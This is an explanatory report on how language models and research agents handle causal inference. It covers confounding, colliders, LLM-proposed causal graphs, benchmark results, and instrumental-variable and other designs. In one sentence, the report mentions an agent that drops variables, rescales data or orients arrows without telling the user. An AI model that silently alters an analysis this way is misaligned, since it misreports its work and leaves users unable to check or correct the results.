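# Language models as causal reasoners in science, and the safety of research agents

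## Causal questions and the jobs given to language models

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies how changing one thing affects another, such as whether a drug cures a disease or a higher price cuts sales. Scientists settle such questions by experiment where they can. Where an experiment would cost too much or harm people, they use records of what happened without one, and they need assumptions about how those records came about. Scientists now give parts of this work to large language models, which are programs trained on very large bodies of text to predict how a text continues. Many of these models run as research agents, which work in a loop and use tools such as code, databases or laboratory equipment to pursue a research task. Researchers can already delegate literature search, data analysis and programming to such agents, as Lotz and Wenzel (2026) describe in *Research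 with AI Agents*, while laboratory work can so far be only partly automated.

### Three levels of question

A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causation, sorts causal questions into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018).

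The association level concerns P(y | x), the probability of outcome y among cases where an observer sees x. An example is what a symptom indicates about a disease. The intervention level concerns P(y | do(x)), the probability of y when somebody sets X to x from outside. An example is whether an aspirin will cure my headache. The counterfactual level concerns a case that has already happened, such as whether my headache, which went away after I took an aspirin, would have gone away without it. Pearl writes the counterfactual probability as P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that the outcome would have been y under x, given that x′ and y′ actually occurred.

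An answer at a higher level yields the answers below it, but not the reverse. Pearl gives the example of a shop that wants to double a price. Its sales records may well include weeks at the double price, but the price was doubled then for some other reason, perhaps a shortage. Customers may react differently when the shop simply changes the label, and more records of the same kind would not show how.

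Pearl concluded in 2018 that machine learning, which fitted patterns to observed data, could not get past association. That conclusion is now dated, because text is full of reports of experiments and an agent with tools can run its own. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proved that any agent which solves a decision task robustly must have learned a causal model of the process behind its data, whatever its architecture. But a good score on familiar tasks does not establish robustness, so researchers still have to test whether a particular model has the right causal picture of a particular problem.

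### Potential outcomes, and a treatment that seems to harm

Statisticians have a second vocabulary for causal effects, which goes back to Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin. Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. The causal effect for that patient is the difference between them. Nobody observes both, so researchers instead estimate an average over a population, the average treatment effect E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E stands for the mean. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (Imbens, 2019) regards the two vocabularies as complementary, and this section uses both.

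Take an invented hospital with records of 800 patients.

| | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 300 | 120 (40%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Mild | 100 | 80 (80%) | 300 | 210 (70%) |
| All | 400 | 200 (50%) | 400 | 240 (60%) |

Among both severe and mild patients, the recovery rate was 10 percentage points higher for those who were treated. Overall, though, 50% of treated patients recovered against 60% of untreated patients, which makes the treatment look harmful. The doctors gave the treatment mostly to people who were already very ill. Severity is therefore a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome, and it lowers the treated group's overall recovery rate.

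The repair is to compare like with like and then average over the whole population. Pearl's adjustment formula does this, with Z standing for severity:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

Half of the 800 patients are severe and half are mild. If everyone were treated, the expected recovery rate would be 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.60. If no one were treated, it would be 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.50. The average treatment effect is therefore plus 10 points, whereas the crude comparison gave minus 10. The crude comparison uses the same recovery rates but weights them by the mix of patients in each group, which depends on whom the doctors chose to treat. For treated patients, this gives 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.50.

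The data still can't settle questions at the counterfactual level, such as whether a mild patient who took the treatment and recovered would have recovered without it. Recovery rates of 80% with treatment and 70% without would arise if the treatment helped 10% of mild patients and harmed none, or if it helped 30% and harmed 20%. So the chance that the treatment caused this patient's recovery is anywhere between 12.5% (10/80) and 37.5% (30/80). As Imbens notes, most counterfactual questions depend on how a person's two potential outcomes are related, and the data only narrow that down to a range.

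### What the graph adds to the table

Adjusting for severity was right because severity came before the treatment, which the table doesn't show. A causal graph makes such assumptions explicit. Its arrows run from causes to their direct effects, without loops, and here they run from severity to treatment, from severity to recovery and from treatment to recovery. A structural causal model adds an equation for how each variable arises from its direct causes and chance. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) represents do(X = x) by replacing the equation for X with the constant x. In the hospital example, this removes the arrow from severity to treatment, which is why the formula weights by P(z), the mix of severity in the whole population.

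Suppose instead that the numbers are the same, but nurses assigned the treatment by coin toss and a clerk recorded severity a week later. Severity is then a mediator, a step on the path from treatment to outcome. Three quarters of the treated patients became severe cases, compared with one quarter of the untreated, so the treatment made people sicker. The crude figure of minus 10 points is the correct total effect, and adjusting for severity would hide the harm. The same table supports opposite advice under the two stories, and no statistical test on it can show which is true. As Pearl points out, a graph like this one, with an arrow between every pair of variables, has no testable implications, so the estimate depends entirely on the assumptions.

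A collider is a common effect of two variables. It causes bias only when an analyst selects on it or adjusts for it, which can create a false association between the two variables. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022) gives the old example of studies that recruit only hospital patients. Two risk factors that are unrelated in the general population can appear to exclude each other in these studies, since a patient who lacks one probably came in because of the other. Controlling for every measured variable is therefore a bad idea, and an agent working with a dataset of many variables can easily do it.

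All of this happens before anyone computes a number, and it is called identification. Identification means showing that, under stated assumptions, the available kind of data would yield the estimand, which is the exact causal quantity a study sets out to measure. Igelström and colleagues list the usual assumptions. In the hospital example, these are that treated and untreated patients within each severity group would have fared alike under the same care; that patients in every group had some chance of either option; that "the treatment" means one well-defined thing; and that one patient's treatment does not affect another's recovery. When no acceptable assumptions are enough to identify the effect, the right response is to decline to estimate it.

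Estimation follows identification and computes the identified quantity, with its uncertainty, from a finite sample. For the 800 patients, the adjusted effect of 10 points has a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 17. The crude comparison has an equally narrow interval, from about minus 17 to minus 3. Ten times as many records would narrow both intervals, but the crude one would narrow around the wrong value.

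Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026) tested the two steps separately in *CausalReasoningBenchmark*, a set of 174 questions from published studies and textbooks. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 named the right broad design, such as a comparison of changes over time between two groups, in 81% of cases, and specified the whole design correctly in 38%. Some of that gap comes from 28 cases in which the model picked the right design but gave the target quantity the wrong name. Its numerical estimate still fell inside the reference answer's confidence interval 83% of the time, so scoring only the estimate would not have shown how often the stated reasoning was incomplete or wrong.

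### How a research agent works

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment, and uses "harness" to mean the instructions and guardrails the model operates under. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses the word more broadly, for the software around a model that prompts it, passes its requests to tools and returns the results. This report calls that software the scaffold.

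Bolin (2026) describes the cycle in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, about OpenAI's programming agent. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message or a tool call, for instance to run a command. After a tool call, the scaffold runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model produces a final message. The model produces only text, some of which the scaffold turns into commands. By the time the final message arrives, the agent may have changed files or anything else its tools can reach.

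Bolin explains that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the history grows too long, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter version. If the shorter version leaves out a caveat about the data, every later step will miss it unless the agent goes back and looks. The restrictions on what the agent can access also cover less than a user may expect. In Bolin's account, Codex confines its own command tool to a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, but tools that users connect from outside have to enforce their own limits.

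*ACED*, a benchmark by Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), tests a scientific version of the loop. The agent faces a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse or a bioreactor, whose output has dropped. On each turn it can measure the system as it runs, intervene on any of about 25 controls, write code to analyse the data so far, or submit an answer. It can run up to 15 experiments. The best of twelve models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, found a working repair and explained it correctly in 43% of the systems.

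In a companion set of causal questions, the same model got 77% right with a simple scaffold that let it write code, but 41% with one that split planning, analysis and interpretation into separate stages. Claude Opus 5.5 did better with the staged scaffold, getting 94% right compared with 86% with the simple one, so these scores depend on both the model and the scaffold.

The loop also makes Pearl's distinction between seeing and doing matter in practice, because the agent's own actions become part of the text from which it predicts. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) showed that a model which picks actions by predicting the next one can mistake them for evidence about its task. In the hospital records, a treated patient has a 75% chance of being a severe case. Suppose an agent orders the treatment for a patient it knows nothing about, then reads "treated" in its own log and raises its estimate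 of severity to 75%. The true chance is still 50%, because the 75% figure depends on how doctors choose whom to treat, and no doctor made this decision. The paper's remedy is to treat the agent's actions as interventions, so that the agent learns only from their effects.

### Four jobs, and what changes when the agent can act

Researchers can adjust for severity only if someone has thought of it. Imbens complains that the literature on graphs gives little guidance on this step and leaves it to experts in the subject. The first job scientists give language models is to supply this background knowledge, but whether they should is disputed. Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* that an agent may retrieve literature and explain methods but should not supply arrows or constraints. They point out that once the graph exists, it is hard to tell which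 parts came from the data and which from common belief, the wording of a prompt or a hallucination. The hospital example suggests a limit to this position, since the data there could not settle the arrow's direction and outside knowledge was needed. Zheng and colleagues do allow the use of such knowledge, provided a user or expert explicitly approves the assumption.

Checking the source of a suggestion takes work. Lotz and Wenzel report that for current models with web search, roughly a quarter to a half of citations pointed to a real, relevant source that did not support the specific claim. If the agent can also act, it may use an imperfectly recalled fact as a dose or a temperature in a command, without any measurement first.

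The second job is designing an analysis, which involves defining the estimand, choosing what to adjust for and writing the code. Mistakes here can be hard to notice. Zheng and colleagues mention an agent that drops variables, rescales data or gives an ambiguous arrow a direction to make the graph easier to read, without telling the user. If the mistake appears in a report, a colleague may catch it. But an agent that ran the crude comparison and also controlled the hospital's orders would withdraw a treatment that works. On the figures above, 480 of the 800 patients recover if all are treated, compared with 400 if none are.

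The third job, choosing experiments, requires acting before reaching a conclusion. For the hospital, a new trial that assigned treatment by coin toss would be a discriminating experiment, meaning that its result depends on which explanation is true: treated patients should do 10 points better if severity was a confounder and 10 points worse if it was a mediator. But the patients bear the risk whatever the result, and a badly chosen experiment uses up participants or materials and may settle nothing. A model that answers causal questions well may still choose experiments badly. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered up to 96% of the basic questions in Chen and colleagues' companion set, which name the comparison to make, but it repaired and explained fewer than 4% of the broken systems, where it had to work out what to test.

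The last job is interpreting the evidence. In those simulations, only 55% of the successful repairs came with a correct causal account. A wrong account may not matter to a grower until conditions change, or until someone tries the repair in another greenhouse where the real cause is different. It matters sooner in an agent, because the interpretation goes into the notes that guide the next action, so a misreading on the third turn can affect every later turn. A person could intervene, but Lotz and Wenzel observe that the recorded steps of complex agents are usually too long for anyone to review.

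## Proposing causes from what the model has read

A doctor who saw only the column headings of the hospital's records would guess that very ill patients are more likely to get the treatment. A language model can supply the same kind of background knowledge. It receives the names of the variables, often with a one-line description of each, and proposes causes without seeing the data.

### Asking the model and asking the data

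The simplest procedure is to ask a model about two variables at a time. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, asked models questions such as "Does X cause Y?" in both directions and in five wordings, which comes to 100 questions for a graph of five variables. An analyst who only needs confounders can go through a list of candidates instead. Analysts can also request the whole graph in a single prompt. Kitson and Constantinou (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, list all the variables and ask for every direct cause, with one probability that the link exists and another that it runs in the stated direction. In their example, a model draws an arrow from recent travel in a tuberculosis-endemic region to active tuberculosis, with probabilities of 0.95 for the link and 1.0 for its direction.

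Algorithms that infer graphs from data ignore the variables' names. The PC algorithm, one of the best known, starts with a line between every pair of variables. It deletes a line if the two variables are independent, either overall or among cases that share the same values of some other variables, and then adds arrowheads where it can. Suppose A and C each have a line to B but not to each other. If A and C are independent overall but associated among cases with the same B, then B is a collider and both arrows point into it. If they are associated overall but independent among cases with the same B, the data fit A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C equally well. The algorithm then leaves the lines without arrowheads, and more records of the same kind wouldn't determine their directions.

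*When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?* (Mohsin, Ather and colleagues, 2026) shows that for linear models with normally distributed noise, no rule for orienting such a line from the data alone can do better than a coin toss in the worst case. The variable names may contain the missing information.

### The "causal parrots" argument

*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues, 2023) drew attention to the method. It reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 beat the best statistical methods on several public datasets. The models also did well on the Tübingen collection of 108 pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature, where the task is to say which causes the other. But GPT-4 had probably seen the collection in training. *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2024) reported that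 GPT-4 could fill in 61% of the rest of the collection's data table when given part of it.

Zečević and colleagues doubt that a high score on these pairs means much. The collection's curators don't guarantee its answers, and one pair is the week of a measurement and the protein content of cows' milk. The paper's main argument is that text contains the results of other people's experiments, so a program that learns only which words go together can still answer some questions about interventions. For example, a learner could work out from many measurements that air gets colder with altitude, but it could also read this on Wikipedia. Zečević and colleagues describe how text can hold such facts with a "meta" structural causal model, whose observable variables are causal facts about another system. They conjecture that a language model is a "causal parrot", meaning that it gets a causal question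 right only when the fact was in its training text and repeating it reduced the training error.

Their own experiments don't prove this. GPT-3 proposed noticeably different graphs when the wording of the question changed, and GPT-4 was about as bad as GPT-3 at recovering small known graphs. Without the training text, nobody could check which facts the models had read.

Feng and colleagues could count how often causal claims appeared in training, because they used two small models whose training text is public. In the training text of one, OLMo, "smoking causes lung cancer" appears 13,652 times and the reverse claim 99 times. Both models were more accurate on causal relations that appeared more often. This correlation does not by itself show that repetition improves accuracy, since frequently mentioned causes may also be easier to work out. So the researchers invented causal relations between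 nonsense words such as "blaonge" and "goloneke", inserted each into training documents between 0 and 1,000 times, and trained OLMo further on those documents. Accuracy rose with the number of repetitions. When they added reversed or negated versions of a claim, OLMo became less confident in the original.

This is good evidence that repetition produces correct answers in small models from 2024, but it doesn't show that repetition is the only way to produce them. Feng and colleagues also asked models about known causes in different circumstances. For example, rain causes flooding in a monsoon with poor drainage, but perhaps not in a drizzle with good drainage. On one set of relations, GPT-4o affirmed the cause 69% of the time with no context, 92% with a favourable scenario and 27% with an unfavourable one. A program that only looked up the sentence "rain causes flooding" would give the same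 answer each time.

A scientist may not care whether a model recalls a causal link or infers it. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* that most studies mix familiar variables with new ones, so a model that only remembers the links between the familiar ones still saves work. If that is right, models should do well when experts have already published the answer and it is in the models' training data.

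### Confounders in the Coronary Drug Project

*Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?* (Huntington-Klein and Murray, 2024) tested such a case. The Coronary Drug Project, a large trial run from 1965 to 1985, tested drugs in men who had survived a heart attack. In the placebo group, the death rate was 13.1 percentage points lower among men who took their pills as instructed than among men who did not. A placebo can hardly prevent that many deaths, so most of the gap must come from other differences between the men. A 1980 analysis adjusted for a list of confounders and reduced the gap to 9.4 points. Later analyses with better-chosen confounders and better methods reduced it to 2.5 points.

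The researchers collected 172 variables from this literature. Some were confounders in the 1980 analysis, and later experts had added others or considered and dropped them. Another 60, including blood type and short-sightedness, had never been on any expert list. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet evidently knew of the trial, because both mentioned the placebo group when asked about it by name.

In late 2024 the researchers described the problem to these two models and to OpenAI's o1-preview, without naming the trial. A direct prompt asked whether a variable was a confounder and allowed the model to answer that it was unsure. An indirect prompt asked separately how the variable related to taking the medicine and how it related to death. The researchers used a lenient rule, counting the variable as a confounder if the model reported any relation to both, even a non-causal one. The main versions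 of both prompts included three worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o and Claude answered each prompt ten times.

With the direct prompt, all three models recognised most of the 1980 confounders. They did worse on later expert choices, and were more likely to pick variables that experts had dropped than ones that experts had added and kept. With the indirect prompt, Claude advised adjusting for 80 to 86% of the variables that experts had chosen, but also for 65 to 74% of those they had rejected.

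Some of these mistakes may not be mistakes. "Cigarettes per day" counts as a non-confounder in the study because only a sample of the men supplied it, although "cigarette smoking" is on the 1980 list. Huntington-Klein and Murray concede that they cannot prove the experts right wherever a model disagrees. But a flawed answer key can't explain why the models disagreed with themselves:

| Share of the variables | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
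|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in all ten runs, direct prompt | 65% | 63% |
| Same verdict in all ten runs, indirect prompt | 76% | 40% |
| Verdict changed when the answer options were reordered | 37% | 66% |
| Reordering switched the verdict between "never" and "always" a confounder | 5% | 16% |

For the last two rows, the researchers sorted each variable by whether the model called it a confounder in none, some or all of the ten runs. Neither ordering was clearly better, and an analyst would need an expert's list to know which to trust. Recall was therefore a poor guide here, even though the models had read about this exact problem.

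These models are two years old, and the researchers designed the test so that others could repeat it on newer ones. More capable models would probably do better. *SurroPilot* (2026) compared models on an HIV dataset and found that the larger and more capable ones agreed more closely with experts. The dataset also shows why a variable's name should include when it was measured. Experts treated the CD4 count, a measure of immune cells, as a variable to adjust for when measured at the start of treatment, and as a mediator when measured at 20 weeks.

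Models may be more useful for suggesting factors that a study did not measure. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) asked four models for three unmeasured confounders in each of four published studies. For a study of smoking and lung scarring, all four suggested exposure to dust at work and genetic susceptibility. The paper judges the suggestions reasonable, though it had no list of correct answers to check them against. A wrong suggestion also does less harm here, because the analyst only asks how strong such a confounder would have to be to explain away the result.

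### Graphs too new to memorise

Most tests of whole graphs use a few old examples, such as Asia, an eight-variable network for diagnosing lung disease. Srivastava and colleagues asked GPT-4 to list the variables of six benchmark networks, giving it only their names, and it listed them perfectly for three. When they also gave it the variables of Asia, it reproduced every arrow. They conclude that such benchmarks can't show what a model would contribute to new research, and argue for testing on graphs that experts published after the model's training data ended.

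They collected four, on Alzheimer's disease, bus delays in Sweden and two aspects of COVID-19. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of proposed arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found. A perfect score is 1. The last column shows scores for a combined method, in which the PC algorithm must keep every arrow the model proposes.

| Graph | Model alone | PC algorithm alone | PC with the model's arrows |
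|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, respiratory (11 variables) | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Alzheimer's disease (11) | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Swedish bus delays (11) | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| COVID-19, complications (63) | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

By comparison, the same querying method scored 0.93 on the Asia graph. Some of that difference is surely because a model can't recall the new graphs from its training, but the new graphs are also harder. The five experts behind the Alzheimer's graph disagreed considerably, and an arrow needed support from only two of them. A new graph can also contain old facts, so these tests rule out recall of the whole graph but not of individual arrows.

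Models recall some of the older benchmarks better than others. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026) found that models recalled many of the variable names in Sachs, a protein-signalling network, but far fewer in five other networks. Mohsin and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the direction of arrows in causal graphs. Its accuracy fell far more when they attached descriptions to the wrong variables than when they removed the benchmark's name. So the model was using the content of the descriptions, though it may still have recognised some networks from them.

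A model can contribute little when the variable names mean nothing. *PRCD-MAP* (2026) used a model's suggestions to help an algorithm identify causal arrows in air-quality and medical data. The suggestions raised the algorithm's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a true arrow above a false one, by 0.067 and 0.089. In a traffic dataset, the variables were only numbered, so the suggestions had to come from correlations instead. The gain there was 0.002. Meaningful names don't guarantee success, though. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), the small model Phi-4 judged arrows from names alone with an AUROC of 0.77 on one dataset but 0.47 on another, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

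### What one false arrow can do

Adding the model's arrows raised the score on all four new graphs, but the PC algorithm had to keep them even when they conflicted with the data. A higher average score doesn't guarantee that a graph will give the right answer for the particular effect an analyst wants to estimate.

An invented dataset covers 400 patients. Half of them got a treatment that has no effect, and half of the patients recovered in both the treated and untreated groups. The "clinic visit" column shows who came back the following month. Treated patients came back more often because the clinic invited them, and patients who were still ill also came back more often.

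| | Recovered | Still ill |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 100, of whom 50 came back | 100, of whom 90 came back |
| Untreated | 100, of whom 10 came back | 100, of whom 50 came back |

The true graph is treatment → visit ← recovery. The visit is a collider, so the analyst should not adjust for it. Comparing 50% with 50% correctly gives an effect of zero.

Suppose a model sees only the heading and proposes visit → treatment, since people usually visit a clinic before they get treated. The analyst makes this arrow a hard constraint. Since treatment comes before recovery, the visit must now come before both, so its link to recovery must be visit → recovery. The visit then looks like a confounder, and the analyst adjusts for it. Among patients who came back, 36% of the treated recovered (50 of 140), against 17% of the untreated (10 of 60). Among the rest, the figures are 83% (50 of 60) and 64% (90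 of 140). The difference is 19 points in both groups, so after adjustment a useless treatment appears to produce 19 extra recoveries per 100 patients.

The PC algorithm would have avoided this without help. Treatment and recovery are independent overall but associated among patients who came back, which is the pattern a collider produces.

### Weighted suggestions and fallible experts

When the model's suggestion is used as a weighted prior, the data can outweigh it. The odds of one graph against another, after seeing the data, equal the prior odds times the ratio of the data's probabilities under the two graphs. If the model's suggestion sets prior odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the false arrow visit → treatment, the 400 records can reverse them. By a standard approximation, the records are about 20 times as probable under the true graph as under the best graph with the false arrow. The odds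 fall to 9 to 20, and the probability of the false arrow drops from 90% to 31%. With 4,000 records in the same proportions, it would be about 12%. A hard constraint amounts to infinite odds, which no data can change. *KG-SoftMAP* (2026) uses finite weights for this reason, and *PRCD-MAP* learns how much weight to give the suggestions.

This protection fails when the data fit two causal structures equally well. In the earlier hospital example, the table fits equally well whether severity is a confounder or a mediator. The ratio is 1, so a suggestion that starts at odds of 9 to 1 stays there however many patients the hospital adds. Analysts mostly want a model's help with arrows that the data can't orient, and for those a weighted prior is no safer than a hard constraint that requires the same arrow.

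Combining the two sources still helps on average. Kitson and Constantinou tested this on 26 published networks with simulated data, giving equal weight to three statistical algorithms and three inexpensive language models. The combined graph beat the better of the two sources in 22 networks, with an average gain in F1 of 0.056. The algorithms found 80% of the true links and the models 60%, but the models got the direction right for 96% of the links they found, compared with 77% for the algorithms. Only 7% of the models' false arrows were backwards. In 31%, the real effect ran through another variable, and in 30% the two variables only shared a cause.

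The researchers disguised the variable names to prevent recall, for example by changing "asia" to "endemic_travel". But the model that wrote the new names and descriptions was given the network's definition, and may have included hints in them. A later check found no link between the apparent hints and the size of the gain. The simulated data were also complete and free of hidden confounders, which real data rarely are.

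Other methods treat the model as a fallible expert. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) runs several statistical algorithms and uses the model's answers about causal order to help combine their graphs. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) keeps only the arrows that the model's repeated answers support, and lets evidence from the data overrule them. *Causal Ensemble Agent* (2026) uses the model only to decide how much weight each statistical algorithm gets, which comes close to the division of labour that Zheng and colleagues recommend.

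Mohsin and colleagues examined how much such precautions help. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 about each unresolved direction ten times and accepted an answer if at least six replies agreed and the arrow fitted the rest of the graph. This scored 0.083 higher in F1 than orienting the same lines by coin toss, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.146. But if every accepted arrow becomes a hard constraint, even a low error rate can rule out the true graph. A model that supplies 20 arrows for each graph and always gets one wrong has an error rate of only 5%, yet it rules out the true graph every time. Their method would have needed at least 205 independent test graphs to certify even an average error rate of at most 10%, and they had ten.

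Their alternative is to keep every candidate graph that contradicts the model in no more than a set number of places, and to report the range of effects across those graphs. With a limit of four contradictions, this kept the true graph every time it was among the candidates. But when an algorithm had to find the candidates from data, the true graph was among them in only 3 of 80 tasks, and no way of using the model's advice could recover it in the rest.

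## Choosing a research design and estimating an effect

An analyst who has a graph, or at least a list of likely confounders, can turn to the data. An agent doing this job receives a question, a data file and a description of the columns, and has to return an estimated effect and its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one sample to the next. In most current systems, the language model chooses how to do the analysis and ordinary statistical software does the arithmetic.

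### From a data file to an estimate

In *Facilitating the Adoption of Causal Inference Methods Through LLM-Empowered Co-Pilot*, Berrevoets, Piskorz and colleagues (2025) describe a system called CATE-B. An algorithm such as PC first infers a causal graph from the data, leaving some edges without a direction. For each of these edges, CATE-B searches the scientific literature, and a language model reads the results and proposes a direction with a confidence score. The program then works out which variables to adjust for, and an estimator from a library computes the effect. The language model also decides which tool to run next. The session ends with a list of the assumptions behind the estimate, and the user can go back and remove any that are wrong.

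The choice of which variables to adjust for can matter far more than the choice of estimator. Berrevoets and colleagues ran nine estimators on data about sodium intake and blood pressure, with a true effect of 1.05. When they adjusted for age alone, all nine estimates were positive, between 0.78 and 1.76. One graph algorithm also selected proteinuria (protein in the urine), and adding it turned all nine estimates negative. Proteinuria is a collider in these data because sodium and blood pressure both affect it. Seven of the nine estimates were also negative when the researchers adjusted for every covariate, which they say software libraries often do by default.

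CATE-B tries to avoid relying on doubtful arrows. For each valid set of adjustment variables, it reverses the arrows that the model oriented, one at a time, and notes which reversals would make the set invalid. It scores the set by the largest uncertainty among those arrows, then picks the set with the lowest score. If one set depends on an arrow with a confidence of 0.6 and another only on an arrow with a confidence of 0.95, their scores are 0.4 and 0.05, and the program picks the second. This helps when there is more than one valid set. The hospital example has only one, so the estimate depends on the arrow between severity and the treatment.

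Other systems divide the work in a similar way. According to Sawarni and colleagues, ORCA (Chung, Lee and Lim, 2026) connects a language model to causal-inference libraries to load data, fit models and summarise the results. *Causal-Copilot* (2025) chooses, configures and runs any of more than 20 methods. In *Causal AI Scientist*, the language model reads the description of the data and follows a decision tree to choose a method. The system then runs diagnostic checks and can change the method if they fail. These checks can detect a false assumption only if there is evidence of it in the data.

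CATE-B estimates effects only by adjusting for confounders, and only for binary treatments. Many published effects come from studies where adjustment wouldn't be convincing, because nobody measured the important confounders.

### Three designs for unmeasured confounders

In those cases, researchers look for circumstances in which treatment depended partly on luck or timing. Three designs that use such circumstances make up most of the published studies in the benchmarks below.

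Regression discontinuity uses a cutoff. To learn whether holding a seat helps a politician win the next election, a researcher can compare candidates who barely won with candidates who barely lost. If X is the vote margin and c the cutoff, here zero, the effect is the jump in the average outcome at c:

τ = lim(x↓c) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↑c) E[Y | X = x]

The key assumption is that, without the treatment, the average outcome would have changed smoothly across the cutoff. This assumption fails if candidates can arrange to win narrowly. The result applies to close races and may not hold for landslides. The analyst must also choose how far from the cutoff to include cases, since a wider band gives more data but makes the winners and losers less comparable.

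Difference-in-differences compares changes over time:

τ = (E[Y after | treated] − E[Y before | treated]) − (E[Y after | untreated] − E[Y before | untreated])

Suppose monthly heart-attack admissions fall from 100 to 80 in a city that bans smoking in bars, and from 90 to 85 in a city that doesn't. The estimated effect of the ban is (80 − 100) − (85 − 90) = −15 admissions a month. This estimate assumes that without the ban, admissions would have changed by the same amount in both cities, even if they started at different levels. Researchers call this assumption parallel trends. Records from before the ban can make it more plausible but can't prove it, because they don't show what would have happened afterward without the ban.

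An instrumental variable, or instrument, is something that shifts the treatment D and affects the outcome Y only through it. For an instrument Z, the effect is

LATE = Cov(Y, Z) / Cov(D, Z)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. LATE stands for local average treatment effect, the average among people whose treatment depends on the instrument. The key assumption is the exclusion restriction: Z has no other route to Y. Z must also be related to D, share no causes with Y, and never push anyone away from the treatment while pushing others towards it. Any of the three designs may need controls too, if its assumptions are plausible only among otherwise similar cases.

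Genetic variants can serve as instruments because children inherit them from their parents at random. Several agents now automate this method, called Mendelian randomisation. In *MRAgent*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that searches the literature for possible causes of a disease and then tests them on public genetic data. In *MR-MAS*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) criticise this agent for supporting few methods and for not giving users its code or a complete record of its settings.

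Their own system has six agents with separate roles, such as planning the study and writing the code, and uses existing R packages to compute the estimates. If a script crashes, the system looks up the failed function in a library of method descriptions and gives the entry to the model along with the error message. It stops after a set number of failed repairs. A gene that affects the disease other than through the exposure breaks the exclusion restriction without crashing the script. MRAgent's small selection of methods matters because some Mendelian randomisation methods tolerate a few such genes.

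### Does a year of college pay?

Men with more schooling earn more, but they may also be more able or come from richer families. In *Using Geographic Variation in College Proximity to Estimate the Return to Schooling*, Card (1993) analyzed a survey of young American men, using whether they had grown up near a college as an instrument for schooling. A nearby college makes it easier to stay in education. Card had to assume that, after controlling for factors such as region, growing up near a college was related to later wages only through schooling.

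Suppose men near a college got a third of a year more schooling than similar men elsewhere, and their log wages were 0.044 higher. If the whole wage gap came through schooling, a full year of schooling raises log wages by 0.044 ÷ ⅓ = 0.132, which is about 14% more pay. I chose round numbers for the schooling and wage gaps to reproduce Card's published estimate, which is the reference answer to one of the questions in *CauSciBench*, by Acharya, Zhang and colleagues. The estimate's standard error is 0.049, so the 95% interval runs from 0.036 to 0.228.

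An ordinary regression of log wages on schooling and controls gives a schooling coefficient of about 0.073, or roughly 8% more pay. It compares men with different amounts of schooling who are alike on the recorded variables. If the analyst uses the column that records a nearby college, it becomes one more control.

Card's instrumental estimates of the effect of schooling on earnings were higher than the ordinary regression estimates, even though ordinary regression should overstate the effect if able men stay longer in education and would earn more anyway. The paper's abstract puts the difference at 25 to 60%, but it is about 80% between the instrumental estimate of 0.132 and the ordinary estimate of 0.073. A later review by Card, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *David Card on the return to schooling* (2021), found that similar studies typically gave instrumental estimates at least as big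 as the ordinary ones.

One explanation is that the estimate reflects a particular group. The gains were concentrated among men with poorly educated parents, who would otherwise have left education early, and an extra year may have been worth more to them. Another is that wages are higher in areas with colleges for other reasons, in which case the estimate of 0.132 is too high. The survey data can't fully settle which explanation is right.

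The two methods therefore estimate different quantities. Ordinary regression gives the difference in pay between men with similar recorded characteristics but different amounts of schooling. The instrument gives the effect on pay of an extra year of schooling for men who got it because a college was nearby. Neither is necessarily the average effect for all men, although the benchmark's question is "What is the effect of education on earnings?"

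An agent's estimate of 0.073 would be 45% below the reference value. Acharya and colleagues count an estimate as accurate only if it is within 5% of that value, so this one fails. But it is well inside the reference interval, so it would pass a benchmark that required only that.

### Real data and synthetic data

CauSciBench, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, has more than 300 such questions. Some come from published studies, some from textbooks and well-known datasets, and some from simulations with an invented story. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 54 out of 100 at choosing the method for questions from published studies, averaged over four ways of prompting, and 82 on each of the other two groups.

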